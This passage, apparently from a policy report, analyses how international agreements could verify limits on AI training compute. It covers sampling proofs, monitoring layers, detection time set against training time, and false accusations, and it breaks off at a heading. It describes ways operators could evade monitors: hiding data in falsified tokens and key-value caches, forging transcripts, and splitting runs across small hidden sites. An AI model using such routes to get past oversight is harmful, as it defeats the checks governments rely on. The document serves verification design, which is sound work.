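A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic certificate that an operator carried out a specified computation correctly. It reveals nothing else about the private inputs, such as the model's weights, so it could remove the need for a sealed room. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot. Shavit ruled out such proofs for large training runs for this reason. Sampling makes them more practical for inference, because the verifier can ask for proofs of a few random pieces after the work is finished.

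Cankaya worked through an example using zkLLM, a proof system for language models. One graphics processor (GPU) took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. One GPU can therefore produce about 108 proofs a day. If all of them are valid, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 2.7% of that day's requests broke the rules. With 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of a fleet of 200,000, the upper limit falls to 0.028%, even though the verifier checks only one request in 1.6 million.

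A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for the same assurance, if proving time keeps rising with the square root of model size as it did in zkLLM's tests. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on what monitors count, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a 2026 proposal whose verification scheme would confine monitored chips to inference. If proving a token takes a million times as much computation as generating it, a data centre that reserves 0.1% of its computing power for proofs can prove one token in a billion. An operator could then falsify about a billion tokens before the chance of detection reached 63%.

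The operator could use false tokens to pass information between servers for a hidden training run. Each step produces a token of only a few bytes, but it also produces the model's "keys and values", the intermediate results that the model stores for later tokens. The operator would publish hashes of the keys and values to avoid proving the whole conversation again for each new token. A falsified step could hide information in the keys and values as well as in the token. At about 30 kilobytes a step, a billion steps could carry 30 terabytes, enough for 30 complete updates to a model with a trillion parameters at one byte per parameter, and for many more if the operator compressed them. The tokens alone would carry only a few gigabytes, too little for much training. Including the keys and values therefore makes the possible violation about 10,000 times larger at the same detection probability.

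Another approach is to use more proofs that are each weaker. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al., 2026) describes a method that checks only a sample of the steps inside each computation. This cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds but makes each proof less certain to expose a cheat. If d fell from 1 to 0.1, catching a 1% violation with 95% probability would take 2,995 proofs instead of 299. At one millisecond each, the 2,995 proofs would take three seconds, while 299 proofs at one minute each would take five hours. The trade-off is worthwhile as long as a cheat who gets past one check has no better chance of getting past the next.

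### When more checks do not help

The formula assumes that the operator cannot predict or influence the selection. In *ReplayAudit*, the operator has to seal its records before anyone draws the random numbers that decide which steps to replay. If the operator knew the selection beforehand, it could keep the records for those steps accurate, and even a thousand checks would find nothing.

Random selection can also mislead if the records differ in size. An operator might put a tenth of its computation into one record in a thousand. Monitors can avoid this problem by choosing records in proportion to the computation they contain.

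The list being sampled must also be complete, because sampling cannot find a chip that is missing from the directory or a computation that left no record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes taps on a data centre's external connections and acknowledges that they do not directly prevent covert work inside, though they make it harder to send the results out. Monitors therefore need another way, such as a power meter, to check that the recorded work accounts for all the computing power.

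The last assumption is that d applies independently to each check. In the table above, a d of 0.5 means that each check of an illicit record has a separate 50% chance of recognising the violation, so 598 checks catch a 1% violation 95% of the time. But suppose the operator has a method of forging transcripts that has a 50% chance of fooling every check. If the method works, all 598 checks miss the violation, and if it fails, checking almost any illicit record reveals it. The detection probability is then about 50%, and more checks cannot raise it.

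Forgery is a realistic concern because Shavit's transcripts build on a technique called proof of learning, and other researchers had already shown ways to fool the original version. A flaw in the software that verifies zero-knowledge proofs could also let every false proof through. As a partial remedy, Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, because an operator has to commit to its transcript before it knows which tests it will face.

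### Combining separate methods

Using several different methods could solve this problem, because a trick that defeats one may fail against another. If three methods each detect a violation with probability 50%, and their failures are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so together they detect 87.5% of violations. If they always fail together, they detect only 50%, the same as one method alone.

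Most real combinations of methods fall between fully independent and fully shared misses. Safety engineers describe this overlap with a "beta factor", the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If half of each method's misses had a common cause and the rest were independent, the three methods would detect about 72% of violations.

Checks that are designed separately can still fail together. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who found that programs developed independently for the same task tended to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others and cause several programs to fail even when the programs share no code. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a similar result for AI, in which nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, provided only about two independent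 votes. This matters if monitors use AI systems to examine records. Nine independent judges that each caught half of all violations would together catch 99.8%, but two would catch 75%.

A violator makes the problem worse, because it can look for the cases that defeat several methods at once.

### How independent are the six layers?

Baker and colleagues identified six "largely independent" layers of verification, each meant to be able to verify compliance on its own if fully developed. If each layer had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and all six were independent, the chance of at least one detecting it would be 98.4%. However, their analysis contains reasons to expect several layers to fail together.

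| Layer | Evidence it uses | Weakness it shares with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs made by the chips | Compromised hardware or software; old chips at hidden sites |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Compromised hardware or software; forged records; old chips at hidden sites |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical readings, plus replay | Compromised hardware or software; forged records; old chips at hidden sites |
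| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | A small, loyal group of accomplices |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | A small, loyal group of accomplices |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | A small, loyal group, though only in part |

Network taps that see all the traffic between chips would require redesigned hardware, and Baker and colleagues think that taps placed further away might serve more as a supplement to replay than as an independent guarantee. Analog sensors need replay too. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that a power meter cannot confirm that the declared work took place, because an operator could declare one computation, run another and use the expected amount of electricity. Replay can expose the false declaration, and the meter can limit how much undeclared work the operator adds, so neither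 method can fully replace the other.

The staff-based layers have a different weakness, which is that a government could restrict a violation to a few people whom it had vetted and kept under surveillance. This would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and a secret is hard to keep among so many people. But if AI systems take over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know. Intelligence agencies are less exposed to this problem because they can also intercept messages and break into computers.

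AI could weaken the technical layers at the same time. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that reliable detection would be especially hard if a violator could use millions of AI systems, each as capable as a human expert, to search for vulnerabilities. It proposes guardrails on AI systems worldwide to block such searches. Monitors could use AI to find and fix the same vulnerabilities, but the violator would need only one they missed.

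Independence is most plausible between the technical and human layers, because a flaw in a chip does not stop an engineer from talking. Baker and colleagues add that the human layers also protect the technical ones, since tampering with chips or monitoring equipment requires people, any of whom might report it. The six layers therefore look more like three groups: technical monitoring, reports and interviews from staff, and national intelligence. If the layers within each group always failed together, and the groups were independent with a 50% chance of detection each, the combined probability would be 87.5%, instead of 98.4% for six independent layers.

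Even this is too optimistic for a hidden project that uses old chips. Such chips may lack security features, and nobody has fitted taps or sensors to an unknown building. Tracking new chips from the factory would not reveal them either. Without the technical group, the same assumptions give a detection probability of 75%.

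## Comparing detection time with training time

A 75% chance of detecting a hidden project is of limited use if the detection comes after the model is finished. The time available to monitors depends on how long the training run takes:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s at this rate, 289 days on 10,000 and 7.9 years on 1,000. Breakdowns and preparatory experiments would add to these times.

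### A daily chance of detection

Suppose that monitors have the same small chance of detecting a run on every day that it continues. If detection takes L days on average, the chance of catching a run of T days before it ends is:

P = 1 − e^(−T/L)

Here e is about 2.718. This is the sampling formula applied to moments in time instead of checks. The third column below assumes that detection takes a year on average, and the last column shows the average detection time needed for a 90% chance of detection.

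| H100s | Training time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of detection before the run ends | Average detection time needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 8% | 13 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 55% | 126 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | over 99.9% | 3.4 years |

If monitors took an average of one year to detect a violation, a training run that lasted exactly a year would still have a 37% chance of finishing undetected. For a 90% chance of detection before the run ends, the average detection time has to be less than half the training time.

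The result also depends on what counts as the start of the violation. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site, so an operator violates it by installing the chips, even before using them. If 100,000 hidden chips sat in a building for a year before the 29-day run, the chance of detection by the end of the run would rise from 8% to 66%.

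A constant daily chance of detection is a reasonable model for leaks and defections, which can happen at any time. It overstates the chance of detection for methods that repeat the same observation. If a satellite image cannot distinguish a data centre from a warehouse today, another image tomorrow probably won't help.

### When small sites are harder to find

The table above is based on the assumption that 1,000 chips are as easy to find as 100,000. Under that assumption, a small project looks like a poor choice for a violator because it takes so long. The next table keeps the average detection time at one year for 10,000 chips and varies how much harder smaller sites are to find.

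| H100s | Detection time is the same for all sizes | A site ten times smaller takes 10 times as long to find | A site ten times smaller takes 100 times as long to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 55% | 8% |

In the middle column, a smaller project needs more training time but is harder to find, and the two effects cancel out, so the violator gains nothing by changing the project's size. Shavit's chip inspections work roughly like this. If the difficulty of finding sites rises faster than training time as projects shrink, a small, slow project is the safest way to cheat.

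Evidence from Koopmanschap and Barten suggests that how detectable a site is changes sharply at around 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres but has an array of cooling towers, which are rare on small buildings. In the US, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

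Smaller sites also give investigators more places to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power needed for 100 H100-equivalents. At the midpoints of these ranges, investigators visiting data centres at a fixed rate would need roughly 25 times as long to get through the longer list. A 0.1-megawatt site would take 100 times as long as a 10-megawatt site to train the same model, so it would still be a bad choice for the violator. But if the operator disguised the site as an ordinary business, investigators would have millions of electricity customers to consider, and search time would probably grow by a larger factor than training time.

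Splitting a run among several sites could let the violator train quickly and still be hard to detect. Under the assumptions of the last column, a site with 1,000 chips would take 100 years to find on average, and finding the first of ten such sites would take ten years. If the connections between the sites did not slow the training, they would finish the run in 289 days with only an 8% chance of detection, compared with 55% for the same chips in one place.

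### How better methods shorten the run

The formula treats the total FLOP as fixed, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate comes from placing many models and tests on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models from different years that were never evaluated on the same tests.

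At that rate, a model that takes 289 days to train on 10,000 H100s would take 48 days a year later. If detection takes one year on average, the chance of catching the run before it finishes falls from 55% to 12%. After another year, the run would take eight days and the chance would be 2%.

Later evidence is mixed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The combined reduction is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. At that rate, the 289-day run would take 154 days a year later and have a 34% chance of being detected.

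This is probably too low for large runs, because Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and tested only pretraining. Some improvements are worth more at a larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments in which switching from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at about 10¹⁷. Small experiments can therefore miss much of the gain, though a small hidden project would also benefit less from such improvements than a large one.

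Progress may also have accelerated. The evaluation group METR studied one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, a sixfold yearly gain would become 36-fold, and after one year the 289-day run would take eight days. This is a pessimistic assumption, because models also improve when companies use more computation on them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the acceleration came from efficiency.

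Anthropic's own account supports the view that efficiency matters a great deal. According to a note by the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), the company told him in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that better algorithms had contributed more to recent progress than more computation had. This is consistent with a rapid efficiency gain, but an upper limit on each model's computation is too imprecise to distinguish a threefold gain from a sixfold one.

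The statement started a debate about whether compute limits can still work. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called it very bad news for agreements that rely on compute verification (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that newer methods have cut the requirement threefold. On that guess, an equally capable model would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP, or 289 days on 10,000 H100s. Nesov's figures are an outsider's inferences, and Kaplan says that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have usually been too high.

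Efficiency gains can also make it worthwhile for a violator to wait. A project with 1,000 H100s that starts a 10²⁶-FLOP run now will finish in 7.9 years and almost certainly be caught. If it waits two years while the compute required falls sixfold a year, it needs only 80 days of training. It then finishes more than five years earlier, with a 20% chance of detection during training. If monitors can also find the idle chips during the two-year wait, the overall chance of detection rises to 89%. This is a strong argument for banning undeclared chips as well as undeclared training.

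The violator can only exploit new methods that it discovers, steals or reads about. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore restricts research into AI algorithms. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would instead make such research public, on the theory that every computing cluster large enough to exploit it would be monitored.

### What the proposed limits require

Koopmanschap and Barten compared the limits in existing proposals. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to an existing model. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, both set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP. Governments have used similar numbers for lighter rules. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the European Union's AI Act places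 extra requirements on some models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the US AI Diffusion Framework used 10²⁶ FLOP to identify "controlled models".

These limits allow very different amounts of time for detection:

| Limit (FLOP) | Time to reach it on 1,000 H100s | On 10,000 | On 100,000 | Average detection time needed for 90% detection on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 3 hours |
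| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 30 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days | 13 days |
| 10²⁶ | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days | 4 months |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days | 3.4 years |

A stricter limit on training compute gives more protection against dangerous models but leaves monitors less time. If the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, even a slow investigation has a good chance of catching a hidden project with 10,000 chips. If it is 10²⁴, the same project would reach the limit in three days, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to find a hidden building that quickly. Even 10²⁴ FLOP is a substantial amount of compute. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, which 10,000 H100s could perform in 12 days.

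Strict limits therefore have to work by preventing violators from getting large groups of chips. The 16-chip rule does this, because 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. An operator would have to break the chip limit first to break the training limit quickly, and monitors could detect that while the operator was still collecting chips.

Aguirre and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, reach a similar result by also limiting computing speed. Aguirre's cap is 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the cap would need 289 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The cap in *A Narrow Path* is ten times lower, so the minimum rises to 7.9 years. Chips at hidden sites could exceed either cap, but the excess capacity would itself be a violation, and monitors could look for it from the day the operator assembled it.

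Efficiency gains shorten all these times, because the compute limit has to fall to keep out the same models. With a sixfold yearly gain, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. The average detection time needed for a 90% chance of detecting a run on 10,000 H100s would then fall from four months to three and a half days. A monitoring system that was adequate when an agreement began could therefore become inadequate even if its performance stayed the same.

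### Starting from an existing model

All the times so far are for training a model from scratch, but a violator who starts from a finished model can skip most of the work. The research group Epoch AI notes that when officials drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of all training computation. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, took the remaining 1 to 10%. For a 10²⁶-FLOP model, that is 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 to 29 days on 10,000 H100s. If detection takes a year on average, the chance of catching the project before it finishes is between 1% and 8%, compared with 55% for the full run.

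Developers now spend more computation on post-training. This gives monitors more time if the violator has to repeat all of it, but it also lets the violator gain more ability without a new pretraining run. Rules that count only pretraining would not cover those gains. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training to address this, but 10,000 H100s could reach that limit in seven hours.

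Changing the measure may not solve the problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without getting any closer to a limit on loss.

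Distillation is another shortcut, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A violator might collect these outputs through ordinary use of a permitted model, and monitors at the data centre would see only inference. The hidden project would then need less computation of its own, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much less. In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of open questions that accompanies its proposal, the AI Futures Project asks for better ways to limit what a violator could gain from distillation.

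Stealing a model's weights can eliminate the training time. If a state steals a model that it was not allowed to train and only runs it, there is no prohibited training run to detect, so monitors would have to catch the theft itself. The AI Futures Project's scenario assumes that the participating countries become confident in their defences against theft and resume building more powerful models in January 2030. The AI Futures Project is unsure whether anyone could know early on that such defences work.

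### From detection to action

Detection before the end of a run does not stop the run. The response window has to be long enough for governments to confirm what they have found, decide what to do and do it. If these steps take R days in total, monitors have to detect the violation at least R days before the end, and the formula becomes:

P = 1 − e^(−(T − R)/L)

If the training time T is shorter than R, the chance of stopping the run is zero however fast detection is.

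In an invented example, confirmation takes 30 days, a decision takes 20 and action takes 10. That leaves monitors 229 days to detect the 289-day run, and their chance of doing so falls from 55% to 47%. A year later, when the run takes 48 days, governments would still be deciding when it finished, even if monitors detected it on the first day.

Whether faster detection or faster response helps more depends on the length of the training run. If training takes 289 days, halving the average detection time from a year to six months would raise the chance of stopping the run from 47% to 72%, while halving the response time would raise it only to 51%. If training takes 48 days, faster detection doesn't help unless governments cut their response time to less than 48 days.

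Thirty days for confirmation might be optimistic. The staff at Thorp needed about a month to find the cause of a discrepancy in their own plant, with full access and nobody trying to deceive them. Investigators who suspected a hidden data centre would first have to get into the building, whereas at a declared site they could start examining records and machines immediately.

The decision could also be slow. Scher and colleagues put an executive council in charge of their agreement, initially made up of the United States and China, and argue that a small group can respond faster. That advantage disappears if either country is the suspect. Their draft settles some decisions in advance. If inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing, the operator must switch them off until verification is possible. This kind of rule works at declared sites but not at a site whose owner denies that it exists.

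A response could range from cutting power at a declared site to sanctions, cyberattacks or military strikes against a hidden one. Sanctions can take months to have any effect, longer than many of the training runs above. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open who would trigger a response and what it would have to achieve.

Stopping the chips may not be enough either. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so if governments interrupt a run after 90% of its computation and the violator keeps a copy, it can complete the remaining 10% elsewhere. For the 289-day run, that would take another 29 days on 10,000 H100s. A response therefore also has to secure the weights or the violator's other chips.

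### How much less compute slows progress

A hidden project that aims to match the most advanced models, rather than repeat an old one, also has to do research. It needs chips to run experiments and AI systems that work as researchers, as well as for the final training. The AI Futures Project estimates that a period of rapid AI-driven progress would go about six times slower with a tenth of the compute (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8).

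The comparison is between a project whose compute stays constant and one whose compute drops to a tenth and then stays constant. It assumes that the second project cuts all its uses of compute in the same proportion. In the underlying model, progress slows tenfold at first, then partly recovers as continued software improvements let each FLOP achieve more. The recovery is small if further improvements quickly become harder to find and larger if they do not. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today.

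Suppose a project with full compute could take a dangerous step in two months. With an average detection time of one year, monitors would have a 15% chance of catching it. If having a tenth of the compute stretches the step to 12 months, the chance rises to 63%. The ends of the confidence interval give 44% and 74%. Limiting the chips available to a hidden project can therefore improve the odds of detection more than modestly better surveillance would, as long as the smaller project is not much harder to find.

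A simpler model gives a similar range. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With a tenth of the compute and the same labour, progress is 2.8 times slower. If the researchers are AI systems and the project can run only a tenth as many, labour also falls tenfold and progress is ten times slower. A project that relies on both humans and AI systems would fall between the two, as the AI Futures Project's estimate does.

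Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, are more optimistic about what compute limits can achieve. They studied how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it takes people. In their model, this length grows in proportion to the growth of compute, because better algorithms also depend on investment in compute. Taken literally, the model implies that a hidden project with a fixed stock of chips would make no further progress. But it assumes there is no feedback loop in which AI systems improve their own software without more chips, and the AI Futures Project worries about that loop. Whitfill and colleagues also call their experimental evidence limited.

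Neither estimate fully applies if the hidden project can copy other people's research. It would need few experiments of its own, and its lack of chips would mainly slow the final training. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, legal projects would publish their methods, and each published improvement would also shorten that training.

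## False alarms and false accusations

The faster governments respond to a detection, the less time they have to check it. Acting on a mistaken alarm could mean shutting down a lawful data centre or accusing a state that has kept to the agreement. How often this happens depends on the false alarm rate and, in a search for hidden projects, also heavily on how many innocent sites monitors must examine.

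### Screening 20,000 sites

Suppose monitors screen 20,000 sites, 10 of which are hidden projects, with a detection probability of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. They flag 9 of the hidden projects and about 200 of the 19,990 innocent sites. Only about 4% of the flagged sites are hidden projects, even though the screening classifies 99% of all sites correctly.

The figure of 20,000 is the midpoint of the estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, which comes from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. The number of hidden projects is invented, because nobody knows it. The published counts also cover only recognised data centres. If monitors had to search electricity customers for projects disguised as ordinary businesses, the same screening would give much worse results:

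| Sites searched, including 10 hidden projects | Hidden projects flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 830 (midpoint for data centres above 10 megawatts) | 9 | 8 | 52% |
| 20,000 | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 1 million electricity customers | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |

A second, equally accurate check would remove most of the false alarms if its errors were independent of the first check's. Applied to the 209 flagged sites, it would leave about 10, of which 8 would be hidden projects. But a hidden project would then have two chances to be missed, so overall detection would fall to 81%. A third check would leave 7 hidden projects and almost certainly no innocent sites, with overall detection at 73%.

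Two flags are much stronger evidence of a violation than one. Each flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 90, the ratio of the detection probability to the false alarm rate. The odds start at 1 to 2,000, rise to 1 to 22 after one flag and reach 4 to 1 after two.

Monitors can catch more real violations if the second check dismisses fewer flagged sites. If it kept 99% of the violating sites and 5% of the innocent sites it checked, overall detection would be 89%, but about half of the 19 sites still flagged would be innocent.

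Two checks are hard to make independent if they measure the same thing. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 megawatts. A mine draws steady power day and night, much as an AI data centre does, so monitors who flag it from one month's electricity records will probably flag it again from the next month's. A useful second check would look at something else, such as which chips the site contains.

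### From alarm to accusation

After an alarm, the monitoring body might open an inquiry. Analysts compare the alarm with other records and ask the operator to explain it. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, inspectors visit the site. The body can then formally find that a state has broken the agreement, and governments can publicly accuse that state.

Each step does more harm than the one before if the site is innocent. An inquiry takes a few days of work, while an inspection interrupts the operator and may expose secrets. A formal finding can bring penalties, and governments find it hard to take back a public accusation.

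Let p be the probability of a violation on the evidence so far. Taking the step against an innocent party costs F, and holding back from a guilty one costs M. The step is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which gives:

p > F / (F + M)

The base rate then determines how many innocent sites can reach each step:

tolerable false alarm rate = detection probability × (violations ÷ compliant sites) × (M ÷ F)

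The next table applies both formulas to the 20,000 sites, using invented costs. It assumes that 9 of the 10 hidden projects reach each step.

| Step | F ÷ M | Probability of violation needed | Tolerable false alarm rate | Innocent sites that may reach this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 0.001 | 0.1% | 45% | 9,000 |
| Inspection | 0.02 | 2% | 2.3% | 450 |
| Formal finding | 10 | 91% | 0.0045% | 0.9 |
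| Public accusation | 20 | 95% | 0.0023% | 0.45 |

Under these assumptions, one flag justifies an inspection, because 4% is more than the 2% required. Two flags give 80%, which is not enough for a formal finding. A single false alarm rate for the whole process would therefore be either too strict for inquiries or far too loose for accusations. If governments applied the IAEA's 5% limit on false alarms to public accusations, they could accuse about 1,000 innocent sites.

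The tolerable rates also change with circumstances. If there were one hidden project instead of ten, every tolerable rate would fall tenfold, and one flag would no longer justify an inspection. If a dangerous training run were about to finish, M would rise, and governments would have reason to act on weaker evidence.

Proposals for AI verification offer little help in choosing target values. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues leave political actors to decide how certain a verifier must be, and suggest no figure. They point out that no past agreement was perfectly verifiable. They argue that if a flawless system covered 80% of a state's hardware, the political reasons for the agreement would determine whether the unseen 20% was acceptable. They expect that negotiators could adjust how certain the verifier is by adding or relaxing checks on hardware,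 but that agreements relying on oversight of people would provide less certainty.

Cankaya, whose sampling scheme relies on network taps and replay, wants the two sides to agree in advance on what rate of technical faults would be suspicious. The draft doesn't propose a rate or specify what an investigation would involve.

### A seismic event in the Kara Sea

Nuclear test monitoring has a screening problem of a similar size. Smith (1997), in *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, reported that a planned network of 320 stations would have to sort through roughly 20,000 seismic disturbances a year. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the network would wrongly flag about 200 of them a year as suspected nuclear tests.

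One of these disturbances led to a false accusation. On 16 August 1997, instruments recorded a tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its test site. Two days later, a committee chaired by the CIA told senior officials that Russia had probably tested a nuclear weapon. American diplomats complained to the Russian government, which had signed but not ratified the treaty banning all such tests.

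The committee was suspicious mainly because some of the signals resembled those from earlier nuclear tests and satellites had photographed crews lowering test equipment into the ground at the site. One analyst called the activity "a dead ringer" for preparations for past tests.

Better information was already available. According to Smith, computers at an international data centre in Virginia had taken about an hour to place the event more than 60 miles out to sea. The CIA's committee discarded readings from Russia and Sweden because it considered the instruments badly calibrated. It still thought the event had probably occurred at sea but could not rule out the test site. The alert to policymakers omitted this doubt and mistakenly gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test.

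Norwegian scientists told the Pentagon on 21 August that the event was offshore, but the accusation became public a few days later. The committee accepted the offshore location in early September. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) placed the event 130 kilometres from the test site. The CIA (1997) first stated publicly on 4 November, 80 days after the tremor, that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear. It still could not say whether the cause was an earthquake or another kind of explosion.

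An expert panel convened by the CIA's director agreed that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments at the site in mid-August, which Russia said involved no nuclear fission. But the experiments had nothing to do with the tremor. The committee had treated two unrelated clues as if they confirmed each other, and a Pentagon official thought the activity at the site had made analysts too ready to believe the seismic evidence.

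The harm was mainly diplomatic. Russia demanded an apology, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The Federation of American Scientists expected the accusation to play a key role in the American debate over whether the test ban was verifiable. A White House official told Smith that the episode strengthened the case for the treaty, because the treaty would allow consultations and inspections to resolve such suspicions.

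### When inspectors find nothing

An inspection can correct a false accusation without ending the dispute. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying two ingredients for poison gas to Iran. In *Spy vs. Spy* (van Heijst, 2018), John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalls that officials considered the intelligence "solid gold". Customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's cargo list but could not open it because the crew had packed the containers too tightly.

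American officials first tried to settle the matter quietly. China made it public in early August and denied the charge, while American ships and aircraft followed the Yinhe around the Persian Gulf. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*, a search of all 600 containers in a Saudi port found neither chemical. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens. Some American officials still believed that the crew had unloaded or dumped the chemicals before the search.

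The affair lasted about six weeks. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that China demanded an apology and $13 million. China also argued that American intelligence could be just as wrong about Chinese missile parts in Pakistan, over which the United States had imposed sanctions. Tkacik recalled that China went on citing the Yinhe to dismiss later American claims.

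He never found out whether the intelligence was simply wrong or China had planted it. The possibility of planted intelligence matters for AI agreements because a state that plans to cheat could first provoke a false accusation to discredit the monitors. The incident also shows why governments need strong evidence even for a private complaint, since the accused state can make the complaint public.

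In North Korea, the United States inspected a suspected nuclear site before reaching a conclusion. Satellites photographed tunnels and pipelines at Kumchang-ri in 1989. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, suspicion grew when analysts learned that the crew digging there had also built the country's main nuclear complex. Talks on access began in late 1998, and North Korea asked for $300 million, which the United States refused to pay.

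The two sides reached a deal in March 1999, and 14 Americans visited in May. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the State Department's report, which describes tunnels that were almost entirely bare rock, with no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. In June, the United States announced that the site did not violate its 1994 agreement with North Korea "at present". The qualification was important because the American report also concluded, according to FAS's *Kumchangni*, that substantial modifications could make the tunnels suitable for a nuclear facility.

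This procedure avoided a false finding, but it took more than six months from the first talks and was expensive. North Korea received 600,000 tons of food after the inspection, worth about $300 million by NTI's estimate, though American officials denied that the food aid was payment for access. The suspicion had also put the 1994 agreement at risk. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*, some members of Congress had threatened to stop paying for the fuel oil the United States supplied under the agreement.

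### Iraq in 2002–03

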